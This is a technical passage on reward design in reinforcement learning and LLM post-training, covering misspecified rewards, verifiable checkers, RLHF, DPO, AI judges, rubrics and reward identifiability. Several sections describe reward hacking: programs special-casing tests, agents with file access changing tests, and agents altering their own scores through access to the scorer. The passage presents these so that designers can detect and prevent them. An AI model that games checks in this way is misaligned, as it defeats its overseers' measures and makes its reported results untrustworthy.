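High reward with low success is the obvious warning sign, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* turned it into an automatic rule. After a short trial run, the system raised an alarm if the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The rule catches agents that walk in circles, but it also catches agents that have learned to fetch the key but not yet to open the door, because a reward for partial progress produces the same pattern early in training. In a test with three runs per setting, removing the alarm raised success on one task from 71% to 100%, apparently because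 false alarms had prompted the model to rewrite rewards that worked. Longer trial runs on that task gave more reliable results.

Telling the model about common mistakes in advance may help as much as the alarms. On the same task, a model that saw only its scores and a request to improve reached 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised that to 70.7%, and adding specific alarms raised it to 86.7%, though the last difference was within the noise. When models had the list and a full description of the interface from their first attempt, later revisions no longer gave a statistically reliable advantage for any of three models on two tasks.

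A designer can also test a reward before training anything by checking whether it scores known successes above known failures. Yang and colleagues recorded 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks on a real robot. Rewards that a model had written in a single pass, from the task description and the environment's source code, ranked a success above a failure 54% of the time, little better than chance. Rewards written with their method, which gives the model a map of which terms affect success, did so 96.5% of the time. The failures need to be realistic for this test to work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried an easier version, which checked only whether a reward scored an expert above a policy acting at random, and dropped it because it rejected none of about 600 candidates.

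### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted reward errors into three types. They defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and wrote nine flawed versions in all. They trained policies of various sizes on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. In five of the nine cases, policies with more capacity earned less true reward.

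A reward with **wrong weights** contains the right features but gives them the wrong importance. One of the traffic rewards punished lane changes too lightly, and true performance fell as the policies grew. The other three rewards with wrong weights caused no such drop as the policies grew, so small errors in the weights may often be harmless. But harm can also appear during training. In the Atari game, one flawed reward put too little weight on smooth flying, and true reward rose along with the flawed one at first, then fell as training went on.

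To find this error, a designer can plot each term separately, since a rising total can hide one term that is getting steadily worse. She can also calculate which trades the reward would accept, as Knox and colleagues recommend. Suppose a driving reward pays 10 for arriving, charges 50 for a crash and gives 0 for staying parked. If a trip ends in a crash with probability p, driving is worth

$$10(1-p) - 50p$$

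This is above zero whenever p is below 1/6, so a policy trained on this reward would drive rather than stay parked even if it crashed on one trip in seven. The penalty of 50 is far too small, even though it is five times the reward of 10. Designers can also avoid choosing the weight themselves. Roy develops a form of constrained optimisation in which the designer sets a limit on some behaviour and the training algorithm adjusts the weight to keep the policy within that limit.

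A reward uses the **wrong concept** when it measures something that usually goes along with the goal but is not the goal. In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the designer wants short journeys, but the flawed reward measures average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten slow to 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp for good, the other nine travel at 30 and the average over all ten is 27. The second outcome earns a higher reward, even though the tenth car never finishes its journey. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, small networks learned to merge the car and larger ones learned to stop it.

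Three of the four rewards with a wrong concept led to lower true reward. A designer can detect this when the reward rises while a separate measure of the goal, in this case journey time, gets worse. Checking beforehand that the flawed and true rewards are correlated doesn't rule out the problem, because in most of the tasks they had a strong positive correlation and policies still exploited the difference. Watching the behaviour would also expose a car parked on a ramp, though some exploits are harder to see. In the Atari game, some agents triggered a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

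Whether a reward captures the wrong concept depends on whose goal counts. In the insulin task, the flawed reward was based on the patient's medical risk, and the larger policies did reduce that risk. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure because their true reward was the cost to a patient who pays for insulin and hospital visits. At their prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger policies used so much more insulin that the patient paid more overall. A patient with good insurance might reasonably prefer the risk-based reward.

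A reward has the **wrong scope** when it measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time. If a city monitors traffic only on its highways, a policy can improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets. Pan and colleagues tested one such reward, which tracked speed only near the merge, and it failed. Measurements within the reward's scope don't reveal the error, so the designer has to measure some outcomes outside it, such as traffic on side streets or in the hour after an episode ends.

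In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew. A reward that has worked well with a small model may therefore fail with a larger one, with no gradual decline beforehand. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their action choices with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Each detector did well on some tasks but scored close to guessing, or below it, on at least one other.

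### When a program checks the answer

A verifiable reward avoids some of these problems. A program that compares an answer with the known solution has no weights to tune, and it rewards the outcome rather than hints about how to reach it. But the check is always narrower than the goal, so it can reward a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning or a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the main risk is a wrong concept.

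A maths checker finds the final answer in the text, converts it to a standard form, and compares it with the solution. An error at any step can make it reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. If the solution is 1/2 and the checker compares characters, it will reject 0.5, and training will push the model away from a correct answer. If the checker accepts any response that contains the solution, a model can pass by listing ten candidates. When every reward in a run is zero, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises looking at the answer extractor and the format term before assuming the model is at fault.

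False passes do most damage on hard problems. Let p be the share of attempts that are truly correct and f the share of wrong attempts that pass anyway. If every correct attempt passes, then the chance that a passing attempt is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose f is 2%. On problems that the model solves half the time, 98% of passing attempts are correct. On problems that it solves 1% of the time, only about a third of passing attempts are correct, so most of the reward goes to errors. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a lone success a large weight. In a group of eight answers, a false pass receives an advantage of about +2.65 if the other seven fail. A checker that is good enough at the start of training can therefore be far too lenient once the designer moves on to harder problems.

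#### Code that passes only the tests

Programming offers more ways to pass without solving the problem. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts lists, and three tests check it. A program can pass all three by recognising the input lists and returning stored outputs, without sorting anything. This is called special-casing the tests. A less extreme version handles only the kinds of input that the tests contain. If the model works as an agent with access to the files, it may also be able to change the tests.

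More tests help, especially if they use randomly generated inputs, because the program then has no fixed inputs to memorise. The designer can also withhold some tests from training. If the pass rate on the training tests keeps rising while the rate on the withheld tests stays flat, the model is probably learning the tests. She should also read some of the passing programs, because special-casing that doesn't show in the score is often obvious in the code. She should not repeatedly revise the reward to improve the withheld score, because that would be tuning on the withheld tests too.

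#### Extra terms for format and length

Adding terms to a check brings back the problem of choosing weights. The maths reward above gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for the box and up to 0.3 for brevity. Suppose that on a hard problem a long, careful solution is right 20% of the time and a one-line guess is right 2% of the time, and that both use the box. The careful solution gets nothing for brevity, and the guess gets the full 0.3.

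| Strategy | Terms added together | Extra terms paid only if the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Careful solution | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| One-line guess | 0.52 | 0.03 |

If the reward simply adds the extra terms to the score for correctness, the model does better by guessing. The Amazon team's search model did something similar when it earned a bonus for boxing its answer. With gating, the extra terms count only when the answer is correct, so a careful solution scores much higher than a guess. But the model then earns zero on every attempt at a problem it never solves, so it can't even learn the format from those problems.

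To deal with this conflict, Verma suggests starting with supervised fine-tuning, then adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and then gating the reward on correctness once the model begins to exploit the combination. His advice comes from his own runs on one or a few GPUs, including one run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When he sees that pattern, he looks first at the separate reward terms and then at what the model is doing. The same pattern can appear when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences.

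#### Access to the scorer

These exploits all work through the answers a model submits. An agent that can use tools may also be able to investigate the system that scores it. If an agent found a way to alter its score during an evaluation, the result would be worthless, but the score need not be used in training. In a training run, the same attack would also earn reward, and the updates would make similar attacks more likely.

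## Training a model from comparisons

Preference tuning depends on people's judgements, but asking a person to judge everything a policy does would cost far too much, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare a small sample of the behaviour, less than 1% of it, and trained a reward model to predict their judgements. The reward model then scored everything else. Their procedure is a loop:

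1. The policy produces samples of behaviour.
2. People compare pairs of samples.
3. The designer fits a reward model to the comparisons.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to score higher on the reward model.
5. The improved policy produces new samples, and people compare those.

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and ran all these steps at the same time. Teams that train language models usually finish each step before starting the next, and begin with a model that has already been through SFT.

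### Choosing what to compare

The designer first has to decide how much behaviour to show at once. Christiano and colleagues used video clips of one to two seconds, and needed three to five seconds of a judge's time for each pair. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had shown people whole episodes, but used less than ten times as much human time. A short clip also narrows down which behaviour the judge liked, but it can hide what happens next. A robot that lunges forward may look good even if it falls over a second later.

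With language models, judges normally compare whole answers, since the first sentence of a summary shows little about whether the rest leaves something out. In a conversation with several turns, they may judge only the last answer or every answer. If they judge every answer, the conversation usually continues from the one they prefer at each turn.

The designer also has to decide which models' answers to compare. Public datasets with answers from many models are cheap and ready to use. However, in the *Preference Data* chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert advises collecting comparisons on answers from the model in training or a close relative, because each model tends to write in its own way. For example, a model that never writes summaries as bullet points learns little from comparisons showing that readers prefer prose to bullet points.

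Some pairs are more informative than others. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this made the results worse.

### Collecting the judgements

Judges can rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, or compare answers. Lambert reports that most teams train on comparisons. A common comparison scale has five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie. Even when judges record how strongly they prefer an answer, teams often keep only which answer they preferred. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each video clip and discarded pairs that the judge could not compare.

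A preferred answer may still be a bad one. If the limit is 300 words and a reader prefers a 400-word summary to a 500-word one, the preferred summary is still too long. The model can learn from the pair because it shows how to improve.

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as relatively small. The supplier typically delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer may throw away much of the early data while they work out the instructions. Many teams therefore use a language model to make the comparisons.

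Designers can also build some pairs automatically. In mathematics, they can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. For the length limit, they could ask a model for a summary "in at most 300 words" and then for one with no limit. They would attach both summaries to the prompt with the limit, marking the first as preferred and the second as rejected. Designers can therefore create comparisons from a check they could have used as a designed reward.

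### Fitting the reward model

For language models, the reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and answer into a single number. To train it, the designer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

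where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 2.0 and another a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the formula predicts that a reader will prefer the first summary 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reader's actual choice:

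$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the reader chose the first summary, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the reader chose the second. Training changes the two scores more in the second case. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same losses.

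For each pair of video clips, Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards of the steps in each clip and put the two totals into the same formula. Preferences between clips therefore trained the model to predict rewards for individual steps.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless judges by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, if two clips' scores differ by 10, the formula gives a chance of only about 1 in 22,000 that a person picks the lower-scoring clip. A single slip would then cause a loss of 10 and could distort the scores. The assumption keeps the predicted chance of either choice at 5% or more, which limits the loss from one comparison to about 3.

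### Optimising the policy

The policy then trains on the reward model's scores under the same KL-penalised objective as before:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Teams usually subtract β times the log of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) from each answer's score and run an algorithm such as PPO on the result.

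This objective has an exact solution. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For each prompt, it becomes

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The policy cannot change the second term, and the first is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*.

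The best policy thus raises the reference model's probabilities for high-scoring answers. Suppose only two summaries are possible, a dull one that scores 1.0 and a better one that scores 2.0, and the reference model writes the dull one 80% of the time. The best policy writes the better summary 40% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. An answer that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

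A designer can't usually compute this policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 400 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the best policy by sampling answers and updating the model.

### Collecting again

As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the judges compared, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved results and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages, according to Lambert.

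Each new round of human comparisons adds cost and delay, so many teams have trained on one fixed set. The method that made this popular also doesn't need a separate reward model.

### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

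Any policy can therefore be read as a reward model: the reward it implies for an answer is β times the log of how much more likely it makes that answer than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. Both answers have the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel, and the sum that nobody could compute disappears. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

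$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios for a pair of summaries are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-ratio to 2 for the preferred summary and lowers it to −1 for the rejected one, the policy becomes 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred summary and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The policy then implies a 57% chance that a reader would choose the preferred summary, and the loss falls to 0.55.

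Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it is larger for pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. In this example the margin is 0.3, so the update's weight is σ(−0.3), or 0.43. If the margin grew to 3, the weight would fall to 0.05. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

### What DPO saves and what it gives up

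RLHF with PPO typically runs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that predicts the reward an answer will get. It also has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and trains on existing answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

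DPO saves the most compute when each sample takes a lot of compute to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained an agent that does research over many steps, and used DPO to avoid running new attempts during training. The SFT model made several attempts at each task. Pairing the two best with the two worst gave four pairs per task, and about 21,000 pairs remained in total after filtering.

But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 give the same loss of 0.55 as +2 and −1, although in the first case the preferred answer has become 20 times less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has judged. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used this to explain why models trained with DPO and a low β failed to keep to a required output format. GRPO avoided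 the problem because it trained on the model's current answers, and any answer in the wrong format immediately received a reward of −1.

Researchers describe this difference with two pairs of terms that often overlap, but *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them. Training is offline if the data is fixed and online if new data keeps arriving. It is on-policy if the current model produced the answers and off-policy if something else did. A fixed set of the model's own answers is on-policy at first but becomes off-policy as the model changes.

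DPO can also run online. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge or reward model picks the best and the worst, and the model trains on that pair with the DPO loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline, semi-online and online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline version used answers that the model wrote before training began. Every 10 training steps, the semi-online version in the table updated the copy of the model that writes answers, while the online version updated it after every step. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the answers, and GPT-4o judged the results on two benchmarks.

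| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, although one trains on pairs and the other on scores for a whole group. Most of the gain over offline DPO therefore seems to come from fresh answers rather than the choice of algorithm. Semi-online DPO kept much of that gain and is easier to run, because the model can generate answers in parallel with training. On open-ended requests, though, updating only every 100 steps was unstable. The preferred answers did not become much less likely in these experiments, so that danger doesn't arise in every run.

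In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), Kim, Yun and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the advantage. If the starting model rarely writes a good summary, few of the pairs shown to judges will contain one, and their comparisons will reveal little about what makes a summary good. After one round of training, the model writes good summaries more often, so the next comparisons are more useful. In the worst case, a learner limited to the starting model's answers needs about 100 times as many comparisons to cut its error to a tenth. An on-policy learner needs only a few more batches of the same size. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

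Real judges and reward models have biases that can cancel the advantage of online training. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of its starting score. The paper's explanation is that online training keeps pushing the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label the data. The effect is small and comes from one model, but *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) similarly warns that online training on a weak model's judgements may do poorly unless the reward model is updated along with the policy.

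Starting with online training can also fail. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes two open models that were preference-tuned after reinforcement learning. Online DPO alone worked for the model with 8 billion parameters, but the one with 70 billion began to give short, brittle answers. The developers then trained the larger model on a fixed set of comparisons before switching to online DPO, which improved it in every area. The online stage for the larger model took under 12 hours but occupied 144 computing nodes, 16 of them used only for judging.

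According to *Humanline* (2025), online training can reach better performance but takes more computation and time and is less stable. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adopts a less demanding compromise, in which the model writes one batch of answers before training and the resulting pairs are mixed with existing data.

### AI judges

Online training needs new judgements within seconds or minutes, so in practice a model has to supply them. The simplest AI judge is a general language model that reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Its choice may depend on which answer comes first. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues therefore ran their judge on each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where it picked the same answer both times.

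An AI judge can also give scores, which the designer turns into pairs. For the fixed data in *Apertus 1.5*, 24 models of very different sizes answered each prompt, and a large model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. The developers weighted each possible score by the probability the judge gave it, so 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 produced a score of 4.4. They then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, on the theory that a model learns more from a pair with a wide gap in scores than from two good answers.

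For the online stage, they switched to a smaller, faster judge and used it to score only helpfulness. They had found that the four scores were highly correlated, which suggests that all four may largely reflect a single overall assessment.

### Rubrics

A rubric tries to make the judge's standards explicit by listing what a good answer to a particular prompt should do. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a weighted list of criteria for each prompt before training began. Another model then judged every criterion separately as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The rubric score is the weighted average:

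$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The summary might be graded on whether it states the document's main finding (weight 5), mentions the main objection (3) and avoids jargon (2). If it meets the first criterion, partly meets the second and fails the third, it scores (5 + 1.5 + 0)/10 = 0.65. GRPO can use this score directly as a reward, or the designer can use it to choose pairs for DPO.

Judging criteria one at a time can miss how well an answer works as a whole, so Weng and colleagues also asked for an overall score. They used a program to check exact requirements, such as word limits. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a judge ranks answers correctly, one model's score rose from 66.3 to 78.1 when it used the full method instead of judging unaided.

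A rubric can stop an AI judge from rewarding an impressive answer to the wrong question. Xu and colleagues describe a prompt that mentions the suffering caused by war and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One judge preferred an answer about armed conflict, and another did not decide. Their own judge chose correctly, using a rubric whose first rule was that the answer must address thumb wars.

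Xu and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewarded both when the final verdict matched the preference recorded in their data. They then used both models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% to 42.5% with one round of DPO, 44.0% with repeated rounds and 44.8% with GRPO. Fresh answers helped here too, but much less than in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

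A rubric lies between a designed reward and a learned one. As with a designed reward, people can read the criteria before training, correct them and change their weights, and the same criteria apply to every answer to a prompt. The designer also still has to choose the weights. But no program can check whether a summary "states the main finding", so a trained network has to judge that, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model. Which of the two a rubric resembles more depends on where its criteria come from. Weng and colleagues fixed theirs in advance from the prompt alone, much as a designer writes a reward. Xu and colleagues' rubric writer learned from comparisons which criteria predict people's choices, so its rubrics are closer to a reward model with written reasons.

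## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a reward

A designer knows every number in a reward she writes herself. If she fits the reward to comparisons instead, she sees only people's choices, and different rewards can predict exactly the same choices. More data of the same kind won't show which of these rewards is right. The differences between them are closely related to the shaping terms that a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy.

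### A constant for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x), where c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. For two answers to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

so r and r′ predict the same choices. If two summaries of a report score 2.0 and 1.0, and two summaries of a novel score 7.0 and 6.0, this doesn't mean that the summaries of the novel are better. Readers may have found both of them useless. Only the gap carries information, and it predicts the same 73% majority for the higher-scoring summary in both pairs.

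DPO relies on this freedom. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the best policy, so DPO can choose the constant that makes the log Z(x) term zero. In the earlier example with β at 1, a dull summary scored 1.0 and a better one 2.0, and the best policy doubled the better summary's probability from 20% to about 40%. The rewards implied by that policy are about −0.3 and 0.7. Both are about 1.3 lower than the original scores, so the gap between them is still 1.

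To learn whether an answer is good in absolute terms, the designer has to ask about single answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that give each answer a spread as well as a score. For these models, comparisons determine neither the absolute level of the scores nor their scale. The paper proves that judging single answers against two fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", would determine both.

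### Shaping that comparisons cannot detect

The same freedom exists in tasks with many steps. If γ is 1 and two episodes start in the same state and both end in a state with zero potential, potential-based shaping lowers both returns by Φ(s₀), so the difference between the returns and the predicted choice stay the same. Adding a constant for each prompt is the simplest case, where the episode has one step.

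Clips that stop partway are different. Take the corridor again, with 1 for entering cell 3 and a trapdoor in cell 0 that ends the episode without reward. Let the potential be 0.5 times the cell number, and 0 once the episode has ended. A judge compares two pieces of behaviour that both start in cell 1:

| What the judge compares | Totals under the goal reward | Totals with shaping | Predicted share choosing the one that goes forward |
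|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the goal, or walking back and through the trapdoor | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 73% under both rewards |
| One step forward, or one step back | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 50% without shaping, 73% with it |

The one-step clips end in different cells, so the potentials at their ends don't cancel. Comparing clips can therefore distinguish these two rewards, even though comparing whole episodes can't.

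However, comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1 per step. Both clips in a pair gain the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that this may be one reason why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, have often made every episode the same length. With a fixed length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return.

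### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result. For each kind of data, it examines which rewards would still fit an unlimited amount of data and whether all those rewards would serve the designer's purpose equally well. A designer who only wants the best policy doesn't need to know which reward is correct if every reward that fits leads to the same policy.

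| Data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole episodes | At least that shaping and the scale of the reward |
| The policy of an expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

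All four also leave undetermined the rewards for moves that can never happen. The result for clips of any length is strong because judges can compare a single step with no step at all, which fixes the constant that clips of equal length leave undetermined. For whole episodes, the potential must be the same in every starting state because Skalse and colleagues let judges compare episodes with different starts. People who judge language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the starting state's potential can differ between prompts.

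Noisy judges can reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes and never errs prefers the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, so her choices can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula sometimes errs, and errs less often when the gap in value is larger, so her error rate indicates the size of the win. She would choose the safe option over the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and once in 60,000 if it is worth 11.

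No designer will collect enough comparisons to measure such rates. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and judges whose errors follow the formula exactly, and they acknowledge that real data will not fully meet these assumptions. Their results therefore give an upper limit on what a designer can learn.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

So far, the judge has compared clips by the reward collected in them. Knox and colleagues doubted that people do this, and proposed that they judge how good the agent's decisions were. Let V*(s) be the return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from there. When actions have certain outcomes, a clip's regret is

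$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Regret is the amount of return that the agent lost during the clip. The regret model replaces the total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative of the regret.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. But the steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it, for a total regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the clip in which the agent moves towards the goal.

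The negative of the regret also equals the clip's total reward under potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. The two models therefore agree on whole episodes that start in the same state, if actions have deterministic outcomes. They disagree on clips, where the end state matters, and can also disagree when outcomes depend on chance. For example, someone who judges by results would prefer buying a winning lottery ticket to not buying one, but someone who judges decisions would not.

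To test the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

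The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the usual model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Neither model predicts individual choices well, but the regret model improves on guessing by nearly twice as much as the usual model does. The change in state value from the start to the end of a clip also influenced choices when the difference in collected reward was held constant.

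Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn a reward from the human data and computed the best policy for it. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the usual model, and without those comparisons it did worse than acting at random. The experiment covers one simple game whose rules the participants had just learned, and people may find it harder to recognise good decisions in an unfamiliar task.

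### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people do judge by regret, most reward models fit the wrong quantity. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what happens when a designer fits the usual model to such choices. The function she obtains approximates the optimal advantage

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

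where Q*(s,a) is the return from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. (GRPO's advantage compares an answer with its siblings instead of with the best possible action.)

Treating this function as a reward preserves the best policies if the function is the exact advantage, because the exact advantage amounts to the true reward shaped with V*, the best potential a designer could choose. In simulations where artificial judges followed the regret model, a standard learner learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward.

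The fitted function contains errors, though, so its values for the best actions may be slightly above or below 0. If an agent can collect a positive total by going round a loop, it will never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, it will always finish, even when continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues compared training on the fitted function as a reward with taking the action it scored highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. Extending the clips with steps after the end of an episode, when nothing more can happen, brought the values for the best actions closer to 0.

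A changed environment causes a more serious problem. In a corridor where each step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal in cell 3, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. Suppose a wall is then built between cells 2 and 3, and a door in cell 0 now leads to the goal. An agent retrained on the true reward learns to go back to the door. An agent retrained with the old advantage as its reward keeps pushing against the wall forever, because pushing earns 0 and each step back earns −2.

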